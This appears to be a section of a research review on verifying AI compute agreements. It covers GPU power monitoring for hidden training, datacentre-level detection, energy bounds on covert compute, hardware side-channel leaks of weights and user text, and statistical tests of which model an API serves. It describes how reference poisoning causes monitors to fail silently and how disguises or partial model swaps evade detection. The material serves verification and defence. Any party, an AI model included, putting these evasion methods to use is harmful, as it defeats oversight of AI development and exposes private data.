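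Every inference recording in this experiment consisted of forward passes over whole batches of text, which is essentially prefill. The GPU generated no tokens, whereas a real service would also run decode. Decode, like the optimiser update, is limited by memory bandwidth, so a service that switches between prefill and decode might produce dips of its own. The experiment also ran only one workload at a time, in a loop, on one chip.

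### Comparing the chip with its declared work

A classifier trained on known disguises may fail on a new one. Kimpson avoided this problem by giving the detector no examples of training. Instead, the verifier records the current during the workloads that the operator has declared, and raises an alarm if the current later doesn't match these reference recordings.

The method uses an isolation forest of 500 trees. Each tree repeatedly splits the reference recordings, choosing a feature and a cut-off at random. An ordinary recording has many near neighbours, so it takes many splits to separate it from the rest, while an unusual one is separated after a few. A new five-second window scores higher the faster the trees isolate it. The alarm threshold is set so that 95% of the windows from a separate set of declared recordings score below it.

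Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by an H200 running a small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling. When the reference included all three, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows of prohibited training, including training under five kinds of disguise, without earlier examples of any of them.

For continuous monitoring, the detector scored a new window every second and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows were suspicious. The test day included 188 complete episodes of training hidden within declared serving, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The detector detected all of them, but in 47 cases an alarm was already active when the episode began. The median delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds.

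The evidence on false alarms is much weaker. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for all but 28 minutes. It raised no alarms during those 28 minutes of decode, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about six an hour. The test day included no prefill. Even one alarm an hour would be a serious burden across thousands of chips, a problem discussed later in the comparison of verification settings.

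An alarm shows only that the work does not match the declaration. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time that the GPU was doing undeclared work unrelated to AI, and it also flagged training runs that discarded every update and so left the model unchanged. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but is not itself evidence of a violation.

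Kimpson also trained a classifier on the same GPU, using examples of training. It too found all 188 episodes, but it raised three false alarms during the 28 minutes of decode. The difference was larger for classifiers built from another study's data. A forest classifier fitted to Gargiulo and Kulp's ordinary recordings missed every window of the hidden run that looked most like declared work. Adding their disguised recordings raised detection of that run to 100%, but the classifier then also labelled 100% of honest prefill as training. A verifier who had bought either version would not have known which error to expect. The comparison is slightly unfair to the original work, because the rebuilt classifier used a lower sampling rate and reached 91% accuracy on the original traces instead of 97%.

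### Loud and silent failure

Recording the reference on the operator's chip gives the operator a chance to interfere with it. Even without interference, the reference can be incomplete. Kimpson distinguishes loud failure from silent failure. In a loud failure, a faulty monitor raises alarms on declared work, which reveals the fault. In a silent failure, it misses hidden training while appearing to work normally.

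Which one occurs depends on where the fault is. The reference consists of the examples the forest learns from and the recordings that set the threshold.

| Content of the reference | Hidden training | Declared work | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every declared workload among the examples; decode and idle for the threshold | All 188 episodes found | One alarm in 8.8 hours | None |
| Decode only, in both parts | Flagged | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
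| Decode only among the examples; decode and idle for the threshold | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms | Silent |
| Training makes up 5% of the threshold recordings | The run closest to declared work is missed entirely | Fewer windows flagged than before | Silent |
| Training makes up 7% of the examples | Full retraining of the model is missed entirely | Fewer windows flagged than before | Silent |

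If idle time is left out of both the forest's examples and the data used to set the threshold, the monitor is useless, but inspectors would notice within minutes. Omitting it only from the examples is far more dangerous. The forest then gives idle windows very high scores because its examples included none, and the threshold rises to accommodate them. In this case it rose from 0.629 to 0.786, so hidden training scored below it and went undetected.

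A small amount of training in the recordings used to set the threshold has the same effect. If the rule allows 5% of those recordings to score above the threshold, the threshold moves up into the range of training scores once training makes up 5% of them. In Kimpson's data, 18 windows of training (90 seconds of current) were enough when added to about half an hour of threshold recordings.

A verifier can test for silent failure by running some known training on the GPU and checking that the monitor flags it. A single trial would expose the idle-time fault, because the monitor with that fault flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. But ordinary training is relatively easy to recognise. When 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold contained training, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed the hidden run completely. The trial must therefore include work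 that closely resembles the declared workload. This means the verifier still has to anticipate some disguises, which the reference was supposed to make unnecessary.

Even with a sound reference, the margin is narrow. In the hidden run closest to declared work, the lowest-scoring window scored 0.658, and Kimpson estimates that a different sample of threshold recordings could have raised the threshold to as much as 0.641. Recordings also vary from day to day. A reference made in about four minutes of one session flagged 29% of honest decode from other days, so inspectors would have to return several times. These results come from one chip and one very small model. The disguises did not adapt to the detector and did not include the kind that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to catch.

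### How much hidden work an energy reading allows

Some agreements might limit the amount of computation instead of its type. In principle an energy meter can help, since every operation uses energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* asks how much undeclared work an operator could do without drawing more energy than an honest run might. It assumes that the meter is accurate, and that the declared work really ran in the declared number format. The total energy is then

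E = (r_d × C_d) + (r_h × C_h) + E_0

where C_d and C_h are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r_d and r_h are the energy each operation takes, and E_0 is overhead. The verifier knows E and C_d but not the rest.

The energy used per operation varies. On an A100, it ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), about 25-fold. The number format explained most of the range, and the values being multiplied accounted for nearly a factor of two. The verifier has to accept a high reading because an honest operator's data might have taken that much energy to process. If the data actually took less, the operator could use the difference for hidden work.

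The paper expresses the largest amount that could remain hidden, β, as a multiple of the work the machine could do at full speed in the declared format:

β(h) = the smaller of [h × (r_max − r_min) + w] / r_h and (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that declared work occupies, and w is the uncertainty about overhead, divided by the machine's top speed. Energy sets the left-hand limit, which grows with h because more declared work can conceal more hidden work. Time sets the right-hand limit, because hidden work has to fit in the remaining capacity. The factor γ is 2 if the hidden work uses 8-bit numbers and the declared work uses 16-bit ones, because the A100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast.

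For declared 16-bit work, the measurements give r_min = 1.10, r_max = 2.19, w = 0.13 and r_h = 0.51 picojoules. The worst case is h = 0.42, where the energy limit, (0.42 × 1.09 + 0.13) / 0.51, and the time limit, 0.58 × 2, both equal 1.16. The meter therefore cannot rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the machine's declared-format capacity. This is an upper bound, and possibly no single schedule can reach it. In an actual test, though, a run with hidden work equal to 0.41 of capacity drew no more energy than an honest run.

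A verifier who knows more can tighten the bound. If the hidden work must also use 16-bit numbers, as frontier training probably would, β falls to 0.66. If the verifier can rerun the declared work on its own machine and measure the energy used, β falls from the original 1.16 to 0.34. Further assumptions about the kind of hidden work and the state of the chip bring it to 0.059. The 0.51-picojoule figure comes from multiplying zeros, which does no useful work. Realistic language-model layers used at least 2.53 picojoules. Using 2.53 in the formula, without rerunning the declared work, gives a β of about 0.40, so there is still considerable room for useful hidden work.

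Re-execution would greatly reduce the operator's privacy. Energy use depends on the data values, so the verifier's machine would need the operator's weights and inputs from the original run. It would also have to run at the same clock speed and voltage as the monitored chip, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* finds no deployable way to check these settings from outside. If the verifier does not know them, β stays near 1 even after re-execution. The paper's measurements came from the A100's own energy counter, which was acceptable in a cooperative laboratory but leaves the accuracy of an external meter untested. A Rogowski coil would be unsuitable because the calculation requires average power.

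### One meter for a whole datacentre

Fitting a probe to every GPU would take a lot of work, so an inspectorate might prefer to put one meter on the building's power supply. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this arrangement in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*.

When thousands of GPUs train one model, they compute together, pause to exchange results and start again, roughly once a second. The study looked for this shared rhythm rather than the dip on a single chip. In the model it adopted, each pause reduces power by about 30% across the whole cluster. A single GPU doesn't have to wait for others, and on one A100 the training rhythm changed a draw of 370 watts by only a few watts. The shared rhythm is also easier to separate from unrelated fluctuations in individual chips as the cluster grows. With 10,000 GPUs, the synchronised signal is 10,000 times that of one, while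 independent fluctuations partly cancel and grow only about 100-fold.

The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, and this defeats a test for one fixed frequency. In the simulations, such a test detected 98% of training runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% with moderate drift. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a tracking method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures the strength of 23 frequencies in each. It then finds the path through the frames with the highest score

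V = (1/N) × [ Σ L(k_j, j) − Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

where N is the number of frames, k_j is the frequency chosen in frame j, and L is the logarithm of that frequency's power relative to the typical level in the frame. Each step to a neighbouring frequency costs one point, so the path follows a strong signal that drifts slowly and gains little by jumping between patches of noise.

The tracker detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a 1% false alarm rate. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, but it must not average power over more than half a second, because averaging over a full second would erase a one-second cycle.

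The most effective of the eight disguises tested hid 73% of the five-minute windows. A training run lasts much longer than five minutes, so Kimpson and colleagues also combine the evidence from successive windows. They turn each window's score into a factor, 1/(2√p), where p is the share of honest windows that score at least as high. A window that only one honest window in 100 would match contributes a factor of 5, and a completely ordinary one may contribute 0.5. The verifier multiplies the factors and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000, so five windows in a row with a factor of 5 are enough. If honest windows are independent, the chance of accusing an honest facility stays below one in 1,000 however long the monitoring lasts.

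With this rule, the tracker caught 87% of the best-disguised runs within a day. Almost all of the rest would never have been caught. The disguise nearly doubled the computation needed to train a model with 30 million weights to the same result, though the increase could be different for a frontier model. A company might find the extra computation too expensive, but a government determined to break a treaty might accept it.

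Nobody has tested this on power readings from a real datacentre, which is the main limitation. Published measurements informed the simulated training, but the authors devised the model of inference themselves and could not compare it with real traces. The tracker also detects a rhythm without identifying its cause, and servers dedicated to prefill, a long batch of evaluations or permitted fine-tuning could all produce a similar one. Batteries between the meter and the chips might smooth out the signal, and a datacentre might install them anyway to protect the power grid. The verifier would then need a meter on the batteries or closer to the chips.

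### What the operator has to disclose

The verifier can train a classifier on current recorded from public models running on its own GPUs, so it needs little from the operator at first. It attaches a probe to the operator's chip and records a few seconds of current at a time, without being told which model is running. The current may still expose secrets, since attackers use similar signals. A false alarm would reduce privacy further, because if the classifier mistakes prefill for training, as one of the forest classifiers in Kimpson's comparison did, the operator can clear itself only by revealing what the chip was doing.

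The declared-work method requires the operator to disclose much more in advance, because the verifier needs a complete list of workloads to include in the reference. For an operator that serves 20 models, prefill and decode alone make 40 workloads. Recording each for 14 minutes on each of three days, about what Kimpson used for decode, would take about 28 hours on one chip. Nobody has tested whether a reference with that many patterns would still be specific enough to exclude training. Each new model would probably need new recordings, and the verifier would then learn about releases before the public did.

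Someone must also make sure that the GPU does no training while the inspectors record it. The coil's readings cannot confirm this, because the verifier does not yet have a trusted pattern to compare them with. Inspectors might have to examine the software or supervise its loading, on a machine that holds the weights. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem in proving that a warhead template is authentic, which a later section discusses. Baker and colleagues propose recording the reference on the verifier's own hardware instead. This prevents the operator from corrupting the recordings, but the declared models then have to run on the verifier's machine, and the patterns have to carry over from one chip to another.

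A building meter reveals less about any individual workload. At two 16-bit readings a second, it would take almost 8,000 years to record as many bits as 1 TB of weights contains. It would still show when the datacentre is busy. The verifier would have to set its alarm threshold using periods known to contain no large training run. Under any of these arrangements, an information barrier could keep the current readings from the verifier, but the operator would still have to disclose its workloads if the check depended on a reference.

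## What hardware signals reveal about models, data and users

Attackers can use the same signals as verifiers. Researchers have tried to recover secrets such as a model's weights or a user's prompt through side-channel attacks on AI hardware, using electromagnetic probes, usage counters and recorded network traffic. Their results indicate what a dishonest verifier could learn from a probe, or a thief from the verifier's archive.

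### Recognising the architecture

A model's architecture is relatively easy to recover because the type and size of each layer determine which kernels the GPU runs. In *InferNet*, Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues (2026) ran 90 neural networks on two types of Nvidia GPU and collected a summary of each run from Nvidia's profiling software. The summary lists the kernels and how long they took, but not their order. A classifier trained on such summaries identified the right architecture every time, and it was nearly as accurate with only three kernel features. Across GPU types, its accuracy fell to 75%.

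These figures probably overstate the threat to large language models. Only 10 of the 90 networks processed language, and the classifier only had to pick from a list, which would not include an operator's unpublished architecture. Developers also tend to build large language models from the same few kinds of layer, so the models differ mainly in the number and width of their layers. The *Wave* method can estimate both, but it needs much more detailed counters.

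Attackers can also recognise architectures without running any software on the machine. Anwar and colleagues list an earlier study that distinguished 15 architectures without error by their electromagnetic emissions, and another that distinguished six with 96.5% accuracy by their power draw. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) held a probe against a Raspberry Pi 5, a credit-card-sized computer, while it generated text with a small language model. Their recording of a single token shows the model's 16 layers one after another.

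This leak would help a verifier check which model is running, but it reveals more private information than the verifier needs if the agreed question is only whether the GPU is training.

### Reading individual weights

Weights are much harder to extract. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) were the first to recover them from tensor cores. They placed a small electromagnetic probe over the exposed chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a circuit board with a small Nvidia GPU, while it ran a two-layer image network. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer.

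The attack works because a chip uses slightly more energy when it overwrites a stored number with one that differs in more bits. An attacker who knows the network's inputs can calculate, for each possible value of a weight, how many bits would change in each run. The right value is the one for which the predicted bit changes best match the measured energy use. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, so trying them all is easy.

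The signal is hard to separate from other activity on the chip, so the attacker has to record many runs. Horvath and colleagues needed 100,000 to 300,000 on average, compared with millions in earlier work. In one example they reduced this to about 10,000 by combining measurements from several moments when the chip used the same weight. They also chose the inputs, setting three out of every four to zero so that each result depended on one weight. Attackers can't do this with a language model, because it converts every token into a fixed list of numbers before the first multiplication. The researchers say that extracting every layer of a network is still difficult, largely because of the computing power required. A model with 500 billion weights has about 1.7 billion times as many as the layer they attacked.

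Horvath and colleagues also tested whether weights leak over a distance. They put an antenna one metre from an RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, with a sheet of glass in between, and ran a language model with about a billion weights. For each weight they attacked, they assumed they already knew seven neighbouring ones. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first among 5,106 candidates for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for a third. They describe this as evidence that weights leak at a distance, but not yet as a practical attack, and say that metal shielding would prevent it.

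Many developers adapt a public model using low-rank adaptation, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the originals unchanged. A thief targeting such a model can download the original weights and has to extract only the new ones. This makes the attack more plausible for small companies' adapted models than for a frontier model whose developer has never released any of its weights.

Stealing a whole model is simpler if the attacker can read data in transit. Anwar and colleagues describe an earlier attack, Hermes, that reconstructed a complete model from unencrypted traffic on a GPU's PCIe link. A verifier who installed a recording device on that link could do the same. PCIe telemetry counters are much safer because they report only how fast data moves.

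### Whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference means trying to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. In *TRANSCOPE*, Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues (2026) claim to do this using only hardware counters, not the model's output. They used Intel processors, not GPUs, and had complete control of the machine. They ran one model on one isolated core and read more than 260 counters.

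The signal comes from how the model reads token data from memory. Each token has a number that determines where its data is stored, and tokens that were common in the training text tend to have low numbers. Familiar text therefore uses a compact area of memory. Unfamiliar text uses more scattered locations, so the processor more often has to look up where data is stored. On a model with 110 million weights, this caused about 20 extra address lookups in a run of 52 million clock cycles. The counters registered these lookups, although there were far too few to affect the running time noticeably.

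Most of the experiments compared film reviews with random sequences of tokens, and the classifier's accuracy was usually above 90%. But distinguishing a film review from random tokens is much easier than determining whether a model trained on a particular review. A harder test compared emails from the energy company Enron with descriptions of medical research. Kalyanapu and colleagues report 98% accuracy on this test, although their results for the three smallest models range from 67% to 80%, and they note that errors remained elevated at every model size. They had also trained the software that splits text into tokens on one of the two collections, which would make the collections easier to distinguish using the counters.

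The researchers argue that, for language models, recognising familiar kinds of text is equivalent to membership inference. The two differ for a patient who wants to know whether a model was trained on their medical file, because a file the model never saw could use the same vocabulary, and produce the same counter readings, as one it did see. The experiments therefore don't show that hardware can reveal whether a particular file was in the training data.

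The evidence for GPUs is weaker still. Kalyanapu and colleagues mention a separate, less accurate attack, GhostTrace, that used GPU counters on image networks. Both attacks also require running the suspect record through the model, which a verifier who only measures an operator's GPU can't do. A verifier who can also send prompts might be able to.

### What users write and what the model answers

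Some models leak users' text more easily than others. Many large language models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains several blocks of weights called experts and the model uses only a few of them for each token. This saves computation, but which experts it uses depends on the text.

In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) tried to recover text from the expert selections of gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers and selects four of the 32 experts in each. They trained a decoder on 100 million tokens of web text. Given only the selections for a 32-token passage, the decoder identified 91.2% of the tokens exactly.

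This is possible because the expert selections contain a lot of redundant information. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts out of 32, so the choice in one layer carries at most log₂(35,960), or about 15.1 bits, and the choices across 24 layers carry at most 363 bits. The model selects some combinations more often than others, so Nuriyev and Kulp put the actual information content at no more than 206 bits per token. Identifying one token from the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes only 17.6 bits. When the researchers replaced some selections with random ones, the decoder became less accurate but still recovered some of the text.

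Nuriyev and Kulp assumed that the attacker already had the selections, so their result doesn't show that a physical sensor could obtain them. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) obtained selections in *MoEcho* using a program that ran on the same machine as the model. Their main target was DeepSeek-V2 Lite running on an Nvidia RTX A6000. The model has 16.4 billion weights and selects six of 64 experts per layer. During prefill, the GPU's performance counters showed how many tokens each expert processed. During decode, the program timed its own memory accesses after each token to infer which experts the model had just used, with an error rate of 3.4%.

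Ding and colleagues report using these measurements to infer private details in health-related prompts with 99.8% success and to reconstruct 92.8% of the model's responses. The prompts were synthetic, and the attacker guessed from fixed lists, including a list of 116 illnesses. A real patient could mention several illnesses or one that isn't on the list. Reconstructing the responses is more serious because it doesn't depend on such a list.

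A busy commercial service would be harder to attack because it generates tokens for many users at once. Suppose a GPU running DeepSeek-V2 Lite is serving 32 users, and the model selects 6 of the 64 experts in a layer for each token, independently and evenly. The chance that no user needs a particular expert is (58/64)³², or about 4%. On average, 61 of the 64 experts would be active at every step, so knowing which were active would reveal very little about any one user. Counts of how many tokens each expert handled would reveal more, but they would still combine all 32 users. This protection disappears when only one person is using the GPU, such as at a quiet hour.

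Models without experts can also leak text. Alhalawani and colleagues studied the last step of token generation, when the model computes its logits. Their classifier identified with 97.2% accuracy which of 50 health- and privacy-related words the model was generating. They used another method to guess words that were not in their training recordings, and the correct token was among the top 100 of about 128,000 candidates in 67% of cases. This narrows the possibilities but is too imprecise for reading a conversation.

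The experiment gave the attacker several advantages. The model had only a billion weights, the researchers held the processor's clock speed constant, and the secret word was always the second one in the response. They collected 2,415 recordings of each of the 50 words. An attacker would not get such regular recordings from a datacentre GPU serving many people.

### Reading topics from encrypted traffic

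A verifier might also tap a datacentre's network connection, for instance to check that nobody is copying the weights out. Encryption hides the content of the traffic but not its size or timing. Most chatbots send their responses a few tokens at a time, so the sizes and timing of the packets depend on the response.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether these patterns reveal what a user is asking about. They sent 28 commercial models questions about whether money laundering is legal, along with questions on unrelated subjects, and trained classifiers to tell the two apart from the encrypted responses. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of money laundering conversations it finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Random guessing would score about 50%.

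Unlike the attacks on weights, this one works on large commercial models and needs no access to the hardware. An internet provider or a government could carry it out. Anyone tapping the connection would also see users' network addresses and could try to link a sensitive topic to a person.

The figures for mass surveillance are less certain. McDonald and Bar Or project that if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, an observer could find 5% to 20% of these conversations with no false alarms for 17 of the models. But their published percentages imply that each test included only about 2,300 unrelated questions, and no false alarms in 2,300 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 780. At that rate, an observer who found a tenth of the relevant conversations would get about 130 false alarms for each one found. This worst case is unlikely because so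 many models gave similar results, but the researchers advise a conservative reading.

McDonald and Bar Or also tested three defences on versions of GPT-4o mini, where the defences worked unusually poorly. Adding random text to each packet reduced the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending tokens in groups of five reduced it from 98.2% to 94.8%, although grouping worked much better for most other models. Inserting fake packets reduced it from 98.1% to 93.3% and typically doubled or tripled the traffic. After they reported the problem, OpenAI and Microsoft introduced random padding, which the researchers think probably removes the practical risk from current attacks.

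A verifier could avoid most of the problem by recording less. To detect someone copying out a terabyte of weights, it might need only the total number of bytes sent each minute. Those totals would not include packet sizes or response times, and they would reveal little about any one user if many users shared the connection.

### What a verifier's probe could pick up

The attacks used very different sensors, and most depended on conditions that a verifier's probe would not normally meet.

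| Study and secret | Sensor | Samples a second | Largest model | What the attacker also needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anwar and colleagues: architecture | Nvidia profiling software | One summary per run | Mostly image networks | A list of candidate architectures |
| Horvath and colleagues: weights, close up | Probe over the exposed chip | 20 billion | Two-layer image network | Chosen inputs and at least 10,000 runs |
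| Horvath and colleagues: weights, at a distance | Antenna up to 1 metre away | 4 million, around the GPU's clock frequency | 1 billion weights | Known inputs, neighbouring weights and 2 million runs |
| Kalyanapu and colleagues: familiar text | Counters on an Intel processor | Totals for each run | 2.8 billion weights | Control of the machine |
| Ding and colleagues: users' text | GPU counters and memory timing | One reading per token during decode | 16.4 billion weights | A program on the same GPU |
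| Alhalawani and colleagues: users' text | Probe under the circuit board | 500 million | 1 billion weights | Thousands of recordings of each word |
| McDonald and Bar Or: topic | Network tap | Every packet | Large commercial models | Sample conversations on the topic |

A coil around the power cable seems unlikely to reveal weights, because the attacks on weights depend on differences between individual clock cycles. In Gargiulo and Kulp's study, 38,000 samples a second was enough to recognise training, but at that rate a 2 GHz chip completes about 53,000 cycles between samples. Components on the circuit board also smooth out fast changes in current before they reach the cable.

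A low sampling rate does not guarantee this protection, however. The distant antenna took only 4 million samples a second, fewer than the 10 million that Gargiulo and Kulp originally took from their coil. It could still pick up traces of the weights because its receiver selected a narrow band around 2,565 MHz, far above the coil's 30 MHz limit, and shifted it down to frequencies that were easier to record. An operator therefore needs to know which frequencies an instrument can receive as well as its sampling rate.

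Slower signals could still reveal a model's architecture. An H200 running a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights in 32 layers needs at least 3.3 milliseconds per token to read all the weights from memory, or about 0.1 milliseconds per layer. A probe sampling 38,000 times a second would get about four samples per layer, which might be enough to count the layers.

Spreading a model's experts across several GPUs could put users' text at risk. Nuriyev and Kulp point out that an attacker might then need only to see which GPU is active at each moment. A verifier with a coil on every GPU would be well placed to do this. The risk would be greatest when the service had few users, for the reasons already given.

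Combining a coil with test prompts also increases the risk to the model's weights. The attacks on weights require known inputs, which a verifier with only a coil doesn't have. An auditor who sends test prompts knows the inputs and can repeat the same prompt thousands of times. The operator could limit the risk by having different people handle the prompts and the measurements, or by not letting the auditor repeat prompts while the coil is recording.

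### Filtering, thinning and averaging

A verifier often needs much less detail than an attacker does, so an operator can ask for an instrument that discards the rest. For the fastest signals, the best protection is an electronic filter between the coil and the digitiser, which removes fast fluctuations before anyone can record them. The operator can test the filter before the instrument is installed. Taking fewer samples is less safe because, without a filter, fast fluctuations can still appear in the record as slower ones, an effect called aliasing.

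But a filter that keeps everything below 19 kHz would also keep the layer rhythm in the example above, which repeats about 10,000 times a second. The verifier could hide this rhythm by releasing only the signal's average strength over each 20 milliseconds. Each average would cover about six tokens, so individual layers and tokens would no longer be visible. Gargiulo and Kulp's rule for detecting weight updates already uses such averages, but it also checks the frequencies within a dip, and the instrument would have to do that check internally.

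Even these averages would show when a GPU starts and finishes a long response. If only one person is using the GPU, the observer learns roughly how long the response was. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work that used the total number of tokens to infer the language of a translation. In their own experiments, timing without packet sizes was a much weaker clue but still better than guessing, with average scores of 70% to 72%.

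Averaging over many chips is a stronger protection. If a building meter covers 10,000 GPUs doing unrelated work, the noise is about 100 times greater than for a single GPU, so an attacker trying to extract a secret from one of them would need about 10,000 times as many recordings to average it away. The shared rhythm of a large training run is still visible in the total, so a building meter can separate the verifier's signal from the operator's secrets better than individual coils can. But it can't show which GPU is responsible, and it would miss training on just a few of them.

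Deleting the raw recordings protects against later theft, but not against a verifier who analyses them first. An information barrier would prevent that. A less strict instrument might release the 30 numbers that Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier computes from every five seconds of current. At 32 bits per number, that is 192 bits a second, which is far too slow for copying a large model's weights but may be fast enough for text. At 17.6 bits per token, it could in principle encode about 11 tokens a second, faster than most people read. There is no evidence that the 30 numbers encode any text, but the data rate is too high to rule it out.

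Apparently nobody has published a measurement of how much a proposed verification probe leaks. The attacks show what other sensors can recover, and the calculations above show only which leaks are physically plausible. A first test could use existing recordings by Gargiulo and Kulp, who measured 17 language models with the same coil on the same GPU. Someone could train a classifier to identify the model from the current, then repeat the test after filtering and averaging the signal. If classifiers could no longer identify the model but could still recognise training, operators would have direct evidence that filtering and averaging protect against at least this leak.

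## Identifying a model from the text it returns

Most people who use a language model have no access to the hardware it runs on. Their software sends prompts to an API (application programming interface), and they pay for the tokens it returns. The API may belong to the model's developer, a cloud company that hosts a freely downloadable model, or a reseller that passes requests on to another company. The customer picks a model by name but gets no proof that the named model wrote the text. Several methods test whether it did using only the text, so any customer can run them without a sensor or the operator's help.

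### Naming a model and comparing two sources

A verifier who knows nothing about a service might start with LLMmap, an early method for identifying the model behind it, published in 2025 by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese. According to Bruckner's *One Token Is Enough* (2026), LLMmap can tell 42 model versions apart with eight specially written queries. It converts the answers into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and a classifier compares these with the answers of known models. The classifier can only choose from the models it has learned, and an operator could learn to recognise such unusual queries.

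Usually the operator has already said which model it is running, and the verifier only has to test that claim. The verifier can collect answers from the service and from a reference, such as a copy of the model on its own machine, and check whether they differ by more than chance would explain. This test can detect changes that nobody listed in advance, such as quantisation or retraining, but it doesn't identify what replaced the declared model.

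### Testing whether two samples match

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) turned this comparison into a statistical test with a known rate of false alarms. In the main experiments, the verifier uses 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia. It collects 250 answers from the reference and 250 from the service, an average of 10 per prompt from each, with each answer up to 50 tokens long.

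Even an honest service will rarely repeat the reference's answers exactly, so the test measures partial agreement. For two answers to the same prompt, let k be the share of positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the two sources is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 × E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two answers from the reference, q and q′ are two from the service, and E is the average over all pairs. Suppose two reference answers agree at 10% of positions on average, as do two service answers, but a reference answer and a service answer agree at only 8.5%. The distance is then 0.10 + 0.10 − 2 × 0.085 = 0.03. If both sources were the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

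Even when both sets of answers come from the same model, the distance between them won't be exactly zero, because the samples are small. The verifier can use a permutation test to estimate how large a distance chance alone can produce. It pools all 500 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 250 and computes the distance between the groups, then repeats the random split perhaps 1,000 times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the verifier concludes that the sources differ. With this threshold, it will wrongly accuse an honest service about one time in 20.

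The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference. Gao and colleagues report a median power of 77.4% across several alterations, including quantisation and a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that some providers add to text). The test also detected retraining more than half the time after only 42 steps.

Those results come from comparing tokens, but commercial services often return plain text without marking the token boundaries. For such text, Gao and colleagues had to compare answers character by character, which made the test much worse at detecting small changes. It still caught a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B, one of Meta's open-weight models, every time. It caught the 8-bit version only 7% of the time, hardly more often than it would wrongly flag a service running the advertised model. It always detected a swap to an unrelated model, and it detected a swap between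 closely related Llama models about three-quarters of the time.

### What audits of commercial services found

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (each a single model served by one provider), covering four Llama models and nine companies. To be fair to the providers, they accepted a match with Meta's published weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision, and they set the false alarm rate at 1%. Eleven endpoints differed from both versions. Each audit cost at most a dollar.

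Failing the test doesn't prove that a provider is cheating. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. But its answers also seemed less varied than the reference's, which a changed sampling setting might explain without any change to the weights. Passing is also weak evidence against small changes, since the test detected 8-bit weights only 7% of the time.

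Later audits of less reputable sellers found worse results. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compares official services with three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to give access to well-known models in places where the developers don't offer them. In 45.83% of its fingerprint tests, the model failed to match its advertised identity, and performance differed from the official service by as much as 47.21%. *AgentProv* (2026) cites a survey of such resellers in which GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, answered requests for GPT-5. Customers already had reason to distrust these sellers, so the figures don't show how common such mismatches are among cloud companies in general.

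### Favourite numbers as a fingerprint

Bruckner found a signal that takes far fewer resources to collect. Like people, language models tend to favour certain numbers when asked for a random one. When asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53.

Bruckner's fingerprint consists of answers to ten such questions, about numbers, letters, colours, cities and the like, each in four languages. To compare two models on one question, he uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

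JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − [H(P) + H(Q)] / 2

P and Q are the two distributions of answers, M is their average, and H is entropy, the average number of bits of information in one answer. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common.

Suppose a reseller advertises Qwen3-Max but sends half of its requests to a cheaper model that always answers 47. The reference always answers 42, so H(P) = 0. The reseller's answers are half 42 and half 47, so H(Q) = 1 bit. The average distribution is three-quarters 42 and one-quarter 47, with an entropy of 0.811 bits. Subtracting the mean of H(P) and H(Q) gives a divergence of 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311. The median divergence for a single question was 0.075 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.489 between different models.

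The calculation also shows how a cautious cheat could escape. If the reseller diverts only one request in ten, the divergence falls to about 0.05, which is smaller than the usual difference between two samples from one model. (In this example a single 47 would be suspicious anyway, because the real model never gives that answer, but most models are less consistent.)

Bruckner averages the divergence over all the questions and accepts the declared name if the average falls below a threshold. He collected fingerprints of 165 models for $34.44 through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers. With all 40 questions, and the threshold set so that the two kinds of error were equally common, the test wrongly rejected 7.3% of honest claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones. With eight questions, or about 120 one-word answers, the error rate was 10.6%.

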